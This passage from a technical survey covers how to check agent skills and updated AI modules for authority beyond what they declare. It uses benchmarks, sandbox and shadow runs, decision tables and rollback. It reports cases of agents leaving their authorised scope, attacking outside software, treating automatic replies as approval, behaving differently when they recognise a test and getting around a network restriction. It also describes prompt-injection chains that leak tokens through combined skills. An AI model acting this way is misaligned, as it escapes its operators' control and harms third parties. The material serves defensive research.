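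*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) introduced SCR-Bench, a benchmark for such effects that runs agents in a sandbox with skills that are harmless on their own. It covers three mechanisms. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In trust transfer, a harmless-looking security or review skill comes before an opportunity to install something harmful. In authorization confusion, earlier context changes which actions the agent treats as needing approval. In one version of the capability-flow trials, the prompt describes an ordinary task and never tells the agent to chain the skills. A trial counts only if the harmful action hits the same target that the earlier skill found, which rules out coincidence.

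Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that looks for these combinations without running the skills. It draws a graph with each skill as a node. It links two skills if one writes a file or environment variable that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. It also links a skill that returns targets to one that acts on targets, and a skill that issues a verdict to one whose actions rely on it. A language model then proposes links that exist only in the written instructions. The scanner flags a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out as a candidate finding. Finally, a language model has to quote evidence for every link and show that the final effect exceeds what the user authorised.

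The scanner was tested on 668 harmful combinations from SCR-Bench and 657 harmless ones, made up of the benchmark's controls, shuffled pairs and benign skills.

| Method | Harmful sets found (of 668) | Harmless sets flagged (of 657) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based scanner | 665 | 9 |
| SkillsGuard, most sensitive setting | 663 | 214 |
| Language model without a graph | 657 | 362 |

All three found nearly every harmful set, but they differed in false alarms. A language model that simply read the skills flagged more than half of the harmless sets, which would make it useless as a gate. In a separate test on 267 sets covering capability flow and authorization confusion, the scanner's fixed rules alone raised no false alarms. They caught 146 of the 150 capability-flow sets but none of the 117 that involved authorization. Skills express claims about authority mostly in prose, and the scanner needed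 the language model to interpret them.

These results may overstate how well the scanner performs, because its rules for targets and verdicts closely match two of the benchmark's three mechanisms. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that SCR-Bench was the only public benchmark with labelled combinations. They also searched for combinations in real software, using 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. They treated each skill in turn as newly added and all the others as already installed. Three outside analysts reviewed what the scanner reported, and two combinations were confirmed.

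One combination joins a skill that retrieves past conversations with a skill that sends Slack messages. The two share no files and neither calls the other, so only the language model's step found the link. If someone plants an instruction in a page the agent reads, the agent can later retrieve it from the history and send a message because of it. In a sandbox with shell commands approved in advance, the agent obeyed the planted instruction in two of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and seven of 12 with GLM-5. The other combination joins a feed monitor with a diagnostic skill that holds an access token. A feed item could cause the diagnostic skill to send its token to an attacker, which happened in five of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and six of 12 with GLM-5. The scanner had reported no problems when it examined each of the four skills separately.

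The search found only two combinations among the roughly 1.26 million pairs that 1,587 skills form. Nobody knows how many it missed, and no user installs all those skills together. The finding is more useful for showing that such combinations exist in popular software by unconnected authors than for estimating how common they are.

### Careless and malicious growth

Most undeclared authority probably does not come from an attacker. When Gandhi and colleagues scanned the same 1,587 skills individually, the analysts confirmed 53 of 59 findings, which represented 41 distinct vulnerabilities, and saw no sign of malice in any of them. Twenty-one let outside content control the code or commands that a skill runs. Eight bypassed a required approval, and five allowed planted instructions to persist into later sessions. The rest involved data leaks and writes to sensitive folders. The analysts rated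 41 of the 53 findings low severity and only one high.

One skill for the Streamlit project instructs the agent to treat the text of a reported issue as a feature specification and to work without pausing for approval. This speeds up programming but gives anyone who can file an issue some control over the agent. A developer could add such an instruction in an update to save time and see no reason to mention it in a manifest. The study examined each skill at a single moment, so it doesn't show how often updates introduce this kind of weakness.

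Careless and malicious updates can look identical to a checker, but their developers respond differently to being checked. A careless developer who learns of an undeclared network call will usually declare it in the manifest or remove it, because either serves the developer's interest. An attacker will look for a route that the check doesn't cover, as Air Security's researchers did when they kept the payload out of the package. A check may therefore catch nearly all careless increases in authority but few attacks.

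### Growth through learning

When a learning process produces the new version, as in *Learning Without Losing Identity*, the module's authority may grow without any developer knowing. The process optimises success at a task, and greater authority may be a means to it. For example, a grasping module might learn to push neighbouring objects aside to give the gripper more room. This would need no more force and no new permission, but the module would now move objects that nobody asked it to touch. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work in which robots taught themselves manipulation skills beyond those in their training data.

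*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how a software agent's behaviour changes when it learns with no attacker present. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from its own attempts at programming problems over three rounds, and was tested on requests for harmful code before and after. It refused 99.4% of them before learning and 54.4% with the learned strategies in its context, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its model weights and tools had not changed. The agent's authority therefore stayed the same if authority means only what permissions make possible, but it grew considerably under the tighter bound that also counts behaviour, because the refusals had been limiting what the agent would do with its access.

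Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering them unasked, though it had permission to issue them all along. To test for such effects, they wrote 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback over what served the user or the company. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this figure measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often agents accumulate one. Newer models may respond differently.

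Learning can also produce entire tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools in nearly 93%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "capability creep" when an agent writes skills beyond its intended scope, such as when a customer-service agent creates a skill for sending bulk email. An attacker can exploit the same process. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may turn a contaminated tool output into a reusable skill, so that an instruction planted once becomes part of its permanent behaviour.

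Before they keep a new skill, such systems mostly test whether it works. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of skills, relies on unit tests, while AutoSkill and EvoSkill ask a language model to judge, and Skill0 applies no check. A unit test for the grasping module would pass a version that pushes other objects aside, as long as it picked up the right one. The survey defines privilege escalation as a skill declaring tools beyond those permitted in the current context. Checking for this is the same as checking permission scope, so it cannot detect a skill that does more with the tools it already declares.

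A further difficulty is that the agent often supplies the evidence for its own promotion. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent that generates a tool may also be the one that validates it. Zhang and Zhang raise the same objection to test results and success records that come from the session that stands to gain authority. Their answer is to fix two things when the user first grants authority. One is a ceiling $B$ on the effects the grant can ever cover. If the system proposes the authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent receives

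$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B,$$

so good results can unlock more of what lies under the ceiling but can never raise it. The other is a list of the changes that the grant may survive, such as an update to the agent's memory. Any change outside the list suspends the grant, even if every effect would stay within $B$.

Zhang and Zhang's scheme separates how much authority an agent has from who holds it. This matters when a learned version requests nothing new yet behaves differently from the one the user assessed. Zhang and Zhang prove that effects cannot exceed the ceilings users have set, but they have not tested the scheme in a running system. The proof holds only if every protected effect passes through a monitor outside the agent's control and no action does more than it requests. A module can break the second condition if its code changes while its manifest stays the same. The proof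 also doesn't cover information that flows between separately permitted actions, for example from the conversation history to Slack.

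## Comparing declared authority with what the candidate does

To find authority that a manifest omits, a checker has to examine the module itself, either its files or its behaviour. Let $\text{Obs}(\hat{c})$ be the set of calls the candidate makes in testing, recorded in the same form as its permissions: an operation, a resource and arguments. The manifest is incomplete if

$$\text{Obs}(\hat{c}) \not\subseteq \text{Perm}(\hat{c}).$$

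A single undeclared call proves that the candidate exceeds its declared authority. If every observed call is within the manifest, that is much weaker evidence that the candidate stays within its authority, because it may make other calls later.

Operators can also compare the candidate with the baseline $b$ by running both on the same tests. The calls in $\text{Obs}(\hat{c}) \setminus \text{Obs}(b)$ are new, even if both manifests permit them. This comparison would reveal the grasping module's change to the motion planner's speed limit, because version 1.3 never wrote a speed limit to the shared file. Operators should run both versions many times, or a rare call may look new only because it didn't occur in the baseline's runs.

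Three methods can supply the observations.

| Method | What goes in | What the checker records | What counts as a mismatch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instruction analysis | the package's files | operations the code or instructions can trigger | an operation outside the manifest | content fetched later, behaviour stored in network weights |
| Sandbox run | test tasks, faults, withheld permissions | calls, refusals, changes left behind | an undeclared call, or one the baseline never makes | situations absent from the tests |
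| Shadow run | live inputs | actions the candidate proposes, beside those of the active version | an undeclared or riskier proposal | consequences of the candidate's own actions |

### Reading code and instructions

Analysing a package's files can reveal operations that no test triggers. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent skills, but it applies a stricter standard than the manifest and looks for privileges that the user's current task doesn't need. In one example, a skill records periods of concentrated work and graphs them. When a user asks for last week's graph, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history for sending. Even if the manifest accurately listed file and network access, the user would not expect the skill to use them this way.

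For an action $a$ and a user's request $p$, the definition is

$$\text{OverPriv}(a, p) = \text{type}(a) \in \mathcal{T} \;\wedge\; \big(\neg\text{Authorised}(a, p) \vee \text{Unnecessary}(a, p)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ contains the sensitive types of action, such as running commands or sending data out. An action is unnecessary if the task still succeeds without it.

SkillScope first builds a graph of the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, linked by the order in which they run and the data they share. It marks an action as a candidate if it doesn't fit the skill's description. It then uses paths through the graph to generate realistic requests. For each request, it checks whether the request authorises the candidate action, and replays the skill with that action removed. If the request doesn't authorise the action, or the task succeeds without it, the action is over-privileged.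 SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for tasks that require it. This reduced the over-privileged actions triggered in tests by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task the researchers evaluated.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope's detection on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.53%. If every skill received a verdict, that score is possible only if SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones.

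Six false alarms in 100 matter more when most skills are harmless. Among 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, SkillScope found candidate actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6%. If its error rates matched those on the labelled set, about 3,900 of those 6,590 would be false alarms. The true number could be much lower, since six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But a deployment gate also handles mostly harmless updates, so its operators should expect a similar problem.

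The removal test also has a weakness with precautions. If a skill saves a backup before it edits a file, and the edit succeeds, removing the backup makes no difference to the task, so the test could classify it as unnecessary. A reviewer should look at such actions before a tool removes them.

Wu and colleagues exclude behaviour that appears neither in the files nor in the replay, such as an attack through an unknown flaw in an outside library. File analysis is also limited for a learned robot controller, because a reviewer can establish that the code is able to command the motors but can't tell from reading millions of network weights when or how hard the arm will push.

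### Sandbox runs and refused permissions

A sandbox run shows what the code does, so reviewers don't have to guess. Qin and colleagues built a sandbox with three modes. One runs ordinary tasks, and another adds faults such as sensor noise, delays or a missing tool. The third, called adversarial-governance mode, is designed to provoke unsafe behaviour and stress-test the permissions. Each run records the module version, task, inputs and outputs, duration, retries, anomalies, policy hits and recovery triggers.

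That record is better for checking a candidate against policy than against its manifest. If a candidate opens a camera that policy allows but its manifest doesn't mention, the sandbox records no policy hit. To catch this, the sandbox has to log every protected call, including the permitted ones.

In a permission stress test, operators can withhold a permission that the manifest declares and record whether the module stops, uses a safe alternative or looks for another route. They can also leave an undeclared resource within reach and record whether the module uses it. For the version of the grasping module that sends motor commands under an old manifest, the sandbox could offer a simulated motor interface and log the first command. Removing the interface would be less informative, because the module might check for it, find nothing and fall back on the planner.

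The record should also include refused and failed calls. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, give an example from a skill for a Chinese social network. After a session with planted instructions, the agent kept trying to install more skills even though the user's program had disconnected. It made more than eight attempts, and the ones shown in the log failed because the names had the wrong format. A log of only successful installations would have omitted these failed attempts.

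In another session with the same skill, the agent scheduled ten background jobs in 29 seconds, each set to run every minute. Such jobs can continue after the session ends, so a sandbox also needs an inspection after the run, covering scheduled jobs, changed settings and files that other modules read.

Both examples come from SkillVetBench, a benchmark that Hossain and colleagues built from confirmed malicious skills on the OpenClaw platform. A language model first reads each skill's instructions, scripts and settings and rates risks such as how easily outside text can redirect the skill and whether its actions can be undone. Suspicious skills then run in an isolated container, with both ordinary and hostile requests. The verdict changes from suspicious to malicious only if the log records a harmful action that the researchers can attribute to the skill.

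Methods that only read the text or match known signatures missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose threat lay in their instructions or in how several components interacted. In the container, confirmed attacks were concentrated in a few powerful tools, mainly those that run commands, write files, install skills or start new processes. Tools that only read data accounted for almost none, although the agent called them often. This suggests that detailed logging is most useful for the powerful tools, but one skill can still read data that another sends out.

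The benchmark is a weaker test of sandboxing because a skill runs in the container only if the language model finds it suspicious and an independent scanner, such as VirusTotal, also flags it. Hossain and colleagues criticise such scanners for missing threats in natural-language instructions, but a skill that the scanners miss never runs in the container, which might have exposed the threat. The researchers also used GPT-3.5-turbo as the agent, which is far weaker than current models. A newer agent might refuse some of the hostile requests, or carry out harmful instructions that GPT-3.5-turbo could not follow.

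### Shadow runs on live inputs

Test designers can't anticipate everything a module will meet in use, so a shadow run tries the candidate on live inputs. Qin and colleagues measure the difference between its output and that of the active version at each moment,

$$\Delta_{\text{shadow}}(t) = d(y_t^{\text{old}}, y_t^{\text{new}}),$$

and also compare the policy warnings and execution records that each version produces. An average distance is too coarse for finding undeclared authority, because thousands of identical grasps can hide one proposed motor command. The checker should compare every proposed call with the manifest as well.

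In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the sandbox detected 24 cases of policy-related drift, 18 stalls and six cases of weakened recovery per random seed, but missed unstable retry behaviour. Shadow runs exposed candidates that retried more often under real observation timing or proposed more aggressive actions near the limits of policy. Qin and colleagues report that shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions, which the sandbox had missed. If the sandbox found only the 48 cases listed above, shadow runs added about 32 detections per seed.

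These are probably counts of events rather than versions, because the screening experiment had only 24 faulty candidates per seed. The experiment supports using both kinds of run, but the 40% share may not hold for a real robot, because the researchers planted the faults and a simulator supplied the "live" inputs.

Small changes can also pass the earlier checks. One faulty candidate raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the threshold of 0.05. Another lowered the recovery score from 0.82 to 0.76, within the permitted tolerance. Shadow runs or monitoring after activation later caught both. A stricter threshold would have caught them sooner, but it would also have rejected more good versions.

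A shadow run never shows the consequences of the candidate's own actions. If $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $f$ describes how an action changes it, then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t^{\text{old}}).$$

In a shadow run, the candidate's proposal $y_t^{\text{new}}$ has no effect on what happens next. Suppose the active version grips a plastic cup with 20 N, and the candidate proposes 28 N. The next camera image shows the cup intact after the 20 N grip. If 28 N would have crushed the cup, and the candidate would then have pushed other objects aside to retrieve the pieces, the shadow run would record neither event. Qin and colleagues note that two versions can't control one arm at once, so they run the candidate in a parallel simulator. A simulator can calculate the effect of the stronger grip, but only as accurately as it models the cup.

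Software modules raise a different problem, because even a request for information can have an effect. A candidate that looks up a web page may send private data in the address. To prevent such effects, operators can block the candidate's network calls and return the responses that the active version received. This works while the two versions make the same calls. If the candidate makes a new call, there is no stored response to return, so the run becomes unreliable at the call the checker most needs to examine.

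### Two model versions with the same access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared successive language models that had the same access and announced the results on 28 September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult security exercises and listed the networks they were allowed to attack. Each model was told in notes that earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. The researchers tested whether a model would leave the exercise and tamper with outsiders' open-source software.

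Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the tests affected no real system. The researchers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity, to measure the model's own behaviour. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage, an attempt to insert harmful code into an outside project, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. They treat the rates as lower bounds because some runs ended before the model could get further. The rates also leave out runs with only milder violations.

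The wording of the scope made a large difference. Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it in early tests. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, this fell to four of 49. A manifest or policy should therefore state that access to any resource it doesn't list is refused. The runtime has to enforce this rule as well, because the added sentence did not prevent the remaining four cases.

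Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs on these ten scenarios. The test software always sent the same automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Sometimes it did so after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A test log should therefore distinguish a person's approval from a default reply, and a gate should never accept a default reply as a person's approval.

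OpenAI ranks the two versions the other way round. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The company concludes that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, because a model rarely gains much by leaving its scope in routine programming, whereas it had little chance of succeeding in AISI's exercises without doing so. A comparison of two module versions should include both kinds of task, especially those where extra authority would help.

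Greater skill can also increase a candidate's authority. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models were authorised to attack, so the exercise measured their ability and not whether they respect limits. The results still show that access that is safe for one version may not be safe for the next.

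### What a test without mismatches supports

Suppose a candidate completes $n$ independent test runs without an undeclared call. If its true rate of such calls is $p$ per run, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 runs with no undeclared calls, the rate of undeclared calls could still be 0.6%. At that rate, a robot that performs 10,000 grasps a week would make about 60 undeclared calls a week.

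The limit applies only to the behaviour that the tests cover. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage in the comparison by Souly and colleagues, but The Decoder reports that in an earlier AISI study it cheated in 11.4% of security exercises, using shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions. Someone who relied only on the comparison might have concluded that the model respected the rules of such exercises.

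The calculation also assumes that the module behaves the same way in tests and in use. Language models sometimes recognise a test. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $p_{\text{test}}$ its rate of violations in those, and $p_{\text{use}}$ its rate in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise. The observed rate is then

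$$p_{\text{obs}} = r\,p_{\text{test}} + (1 - r)\,p_{\text{use}}.$$

If two versions both show violations in 1% of tests and behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, the violation rate in use depends heavily on $r$. It is 1.7% for a version that recognises 40% of tests and 5% for one that recognises 80%. Violations in use can therefore increase even if test scores stay the same. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them.

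Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified its attacks by arguing that the targets were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the violations. They don't regard it as an excuse, partly because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Astra also made mistakes about the evidence. It once cited a code as a sign of a simulation because it thought the code had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. According to Transformer, AISI also observed that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting on real systems in earlier incidents.

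One of those incidents began as a routine AISI test in which agents working on two security exercises had access to the live internet from 25 to 28 July 2026. In ten of 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some targeted real people and organisations. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that these targets were real. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack, but according to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. A test for undeclared authority can therefore cause harm if agents can reach real systems from the sandbox.

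Operators should check a sandbox's permissions before they trust its results. In the exercise on the hardened company network, a faulty router setting let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started with more access than AISI had intended. An agent can also learn more from a sandbox than its builders expect. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in its sandbox had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

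Even a simple module may distinguish tests from real use without reasoning about whether it is being tested. A learned grasping controller may respond differently to a simulator's clean images than to those from a dusty camera, and malicious code can check whether it is running in a container. Live inputs reduce both problems, which is another reason to add shadow runs. But a candidate can still detect a shadow run because its proposed actions are not carried out. For example, if it proposes to open the gripper, the next image still shows the gripper closed.

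## From check results to a deployment decision

The checks and tests show what a candidate requests, where it may run, how its authority compares with the baseline and what it does in trials. A deployment gate must turn these results into one decision. Qin and colleagues use a sequence of seven stages and a short procedure that combines the results. The order of the stages makes sense, but the procedure can activate a candidate without the restriction that made it acceptable.

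### The seven stages

The right-hand column lists what each stage has to do for permissions and authority, which the paper leaves partly open.

| Stage | What happens to the candidate | Permissions and authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | the registry records its origin, permissions, dependencies and estimated risk | operators choose the baseline and fix the files under review |
| 2. Compatibility validation | checkers compare it with the policy, the setting and the active version | the three checks take place |
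| 3. Sandbox run | it performs test tasks in isolation | the log can reveal undeclared calls |
| 4. Shadow run | it receives live inputs but controls nothing | the log can reveal riskier proposals |
| 5. Gated activation | it replaces the active version, fully or under conditions | the runtime grants its rights |
| 6. Monitoring | the system lets it continue, restricts it, calls a supervisor or rolls it back | the runtime can narrow its rights |
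| 7. Rollback and audit | the old version returns if the new one fails | the runtime withdraws the new version's rights |

The three checks belong in the second stage because they mostly use documents: the manifest, the policy, the profile and the baseline's record. A candidate that requests too much therefore never has to run. The agent can't call a candidate before activation because the registry shows it only active versions and keeps candidates and old versions in separate lists.

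Qin and colleagues place all four of their compatibility tests, including the behaviour comparison, in the second stage. But their behaviour checker gets its data from sandbox and shadow runs, which come later. The gate therefore has to combine results twice, first from the documents and again after those runs.

The early results may be out of date by the time the tests finish, because operators may have changed the policy or moved the robot in the meantime. The checks on documents take a fraction of a millisecond in the prototype, so the gate can repeat them immediately before activation.

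### The procedure line by line

The procedure takes one result for each kind of compatibility and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the interface is incompatible, reject the candidate.
2. If the candidate is incompatible with policy, reject it.
3. If the policy result is "review", send it to a reviewer.
4. If its behaviour is incompatible, allow only sandbox runs.
5. If recovery is incompatible, allow only sandbox runs or send it to a reviewer.
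6. If behaviour is "conditional" or recovery is "fragile", send it to a shadow run.
7. Otherwise, activate it.

The policy check can also return "conditional", which seems to correspond to the policy checker's "allow under a restricted profile". No line of the procedure handles this result, so if nothing else is wrong, a conditional candidate reaches line 7 and the procedure recommends activation. For the invented grasping module, the permission scope check returned "allow under a restricted profile" for version 1.3 in the space shared with people, where its 28 N exceeds the 20 N limit. The procedure would recommend activating version 1.3 there without passing on any restriction.

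The interface and recovery checks can also return "conditional", and again no line handles it. The behaviour check can return "suspicious", but line 6 tests for "conditional", which the paper doesn't list as a behaviour result. If the lines are followed literally, 16 of the 144 possible combinations of results from the four checks lead to activation, and in only one of those 16 are all four results "compatible".

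A later stage might restore the lost restriction, because the component that activates candidates also receives the individual results and the current profile. Qin and colleagues don't define how this component uses them, and their screening experiment doesn't show this, since it used numerical scores and recorded only acceptances and rejections.

The paper is also inconsistent about candidates that are incompatible with policy. Line 2 rejects them, while the main text allows either rejection or review, depending on the profile. Rejection is safer if "review" means a supervisor can let a candidate break the policy. If the policy itself is at fault, for instance because nobody has written rules for a new way of operating, whoever is responsible for it should change it and then have the candidate checked again.

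### A corrected decision table

A corrected procedure must assign a decision to every result and carry restrictions forward to activation. The gate applies every matching row in the table below, not just the first, and a rejection overrides everything else.

| When | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the candidate runs | the interface doesn't work, or no restriction makes the candidate usable here | reject for this setting |
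| | it fits only with fewer rights or tighter limits | attach the restriction and check again |
| | policy requires approval, or authority exceeds the baseline | mark for review |
| | a check can't reach a result | mark for review |
| | none of these | continue to the sandbox |
| After the tests | it made an undeclared call | reject until the developer corrects the code or manifest |
| | behaviour or recovery is incompatible | keep in the sandbox |
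| | behaviour is suspicious, or it made calls the baseline never makes | mark for review |
| | recovery is fragile or conditional | activate only with a supervisor and a tested way back |
| | none of these | activate with every attached restriction, after any review |

A candidate marked for review can still go through the sandbox and shadow runs, so the reviewer has test results to consider. In simulation, the profile requires no approval, so the gate only records an increase in authority.

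Let $b$ be the baseline, $G(b)$ the calls that the runtime lets it make, and $A$ the additional calls that a reviewer has approved for the candidate. At activation the runtime grants

$$G(\hat{c}) = \text{Perm}(\hat{c}) \cap \text{Allowed}(\Pi_t, \Gamma_t) \cap (G(b) \cup A),$$

where $\text{Allowed}$ leaves out any call that still lacks an approval the policy requires. If a supervisor refuses the extra force of version 1.3 in the fenced cell, $A$ contains no grip above 20 N, and the module can't exceed that even though policy allows 30 N.

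The next table applies these rules to versions 1.3 and 1.4, assuming that version 1.4 retries as often as version 1.3, can't work without direct motor commands, and has a tested rollback.

| | Simulation | Fenced cell | Space shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.3, before tests | record the increase | mark for review: 8 N more force, two more retries | attach limits of 20 N and one retry, mark for review |
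| Version 1.3, after clean tests | activate | activate if the supervisor approves | activate with both limits if the supervisor approves |
| Version 1.4, before tests | record the increase | mark for review: direct motor commands | reject |
| Version 1.4, after clean tests | activate | activate if the supervisor approves | – |

Nobody approved version 1.2 in the shared space, so version 1.3 has no baseline there. The review must cover all of version 1.3's authority, even after the gate has attached the limits. In the fenced cell, the baseline for version 1.4 depends on whether the supervisor approved version 1.3. If the supervisor refused it, the review compares version 1.4 with version 1.2 and must cover the extra force and retries as well as the motor commands.

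### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer should see how the new version's authority differs from the old version's, the developer's reason for the change, and the test evidence. The difference is most useful when described by its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of agents misusing files and finds that approval prompts usually show a command without its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

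For version 1.4, "new permission: motor control" would be similarly uninformative. A better description is that the module can move the arm without going through the motion planner, which rejects unsafe paths and speeds. The developer wants the module to make faster corrections during a grasp. Operators could replay the module's motor commands from the sandbox through the planner and count how many it would have rejected. They could also compare how often versions 1.3 and 1.4 drop an object. The supervisor could then use these measurements to weigh the benefit of the new permission against the loss of protection.

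The reviewer needs more options than yes and no:

- **Refuse.** The active version stays in place, and the developer can submit a new candidate.
- **Narrow.** The reviewer might allow 24 N instead of 28 N. This is a new configuration, so the candidate has to go back to the sandbox.
- **Approve for one profile.** The approval covers the fenced cell and has no effect elsewhere.
- **Approve for a time.** The new rights end on a set date unless someone renews them. This suits a candidate with a short test record, because the trial period supplies more evidence.

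If nobody answers, the active version should continue. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype has only a simple model of human authority, which doesn't cover delayed answers, several supervisors with different powers or an organisation's rules.

### What an approval covers

An approval should apply to particular files in a particular setting. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, identifies them more reliably than a version number, because a developer can change the files without changing the number. In practice, any change to the files produces a different hash. For a learned module, the hash has to cover the network weights and the exact versions of outside libraries.

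For version 1.3, the record could contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Module and version | grasping, 1.3 | confusion about which release the supervisor assessed |
| Content hash | fingerprint of code, weights, libraries and manifest | changed files under an old approval |
| Profile and limits | strict runtime, fenced cell, 30 N, three retries | use in another setting or under changed limits |
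| Additional rights | grip from 20 to 28 N, second and third retry | broader use than the supervisor accepted |
| Baseline | 1.2, with its granted rights | a later comparison with the wrong version |
| Approver and expiry | name, date, end date | permanent approval on limited evidence |

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a similar record for software agents that spend money. The paper is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body and which carries no official endorsement. Its receipt is a signed statement of what an agent may do, how much it may spend, who holds the right and when it expires. The receipt contains a hash of the original authorisation because, as Schrock points out, two different documents can have the same identifier.

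Under these rules, a checker must refuse if it can't determine whether a right is within the approved scope. Schrock adds that finding each right no broader than the one before proves that the last is no broader than the first only if the method of comparison is transitive. The 10% tolerance in the earlier example of gradually increasing grip force would not meet this condition.

A usage limit could also work for modules, such as a maximum number of emails per day. All copies of the module must share one count, because ten agents that count separately against a limit of 100 emails can together send 1,000.

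Schrock warns that a receipt doesn't show that a person reviewed each later action. Similarly, approving version 1.4 would show only that a supervisor accepted direct motor commands in general. If a movement needs a person's judgement every time, the runtime has to request approval for it separately each time.

### Rollback and the rights left behind

When monitoring detects a problem after activation, the system of Qin and colleagues restores the previous version:

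$$\mathcal{C}_t \leftarrow \left(\mathcal{C}_t \setminus \{c^{(k+1)}\}\right) \cup \{c^{(k)}\}.$$

A rollback changes which modules are active but not what the runtime allows them to do. The paper mentions checking the policy state again after a rollback, but its description of the rollback component doesn't include withdrawing rights. Suppose a supervisor approves direct motor commands for version 1.4, and the runtime stores the right under the module's name. After a rollback to version 1.2, the right remains, and version 1.5 could use it without a new review.

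If the approval is tied to the content hash, the right lapses as soon as version 1.4 stops running. But the failed version may also have received access tokens, set up scheduled jobs, changed a speed limit in a file that the planner reads, or passed some of its rights to another module. These changes need to be dealt with separately. Schrock distinguishes direct revocation, which leaves in place any rights the holder has already passed on, from cascade revocation, which also blocks their further use. A rollback usually requires cascade revocation.

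A rollback should first bring the arm to a safe state, so that it doesn't drop what it is holding. The runtime can then withdraw the new version's rights, restore the old version and grant the old rights again, provided current policy still allows them. Withdrawing rights first ensures that the failed version has no access even if the old one doesn't load. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, 79.6% of rollbacks restored safe operation. These were simulations that could reset the robot instantly, whereas a real arm has to move to a safe position.

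A crash during an upgrade can also leave a new version active by accident. In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused an error in each of 50 trial activations. The system returned to the old version every time when it had code to catch the error. Without that code, the new version stayed active after the trial ended in all 50 cases.

Operators also need a way to act quickly on a warning. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A gate could withdraw network access automatically at the first alarm and leave the decision about the version to a person.

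### How carefully people review

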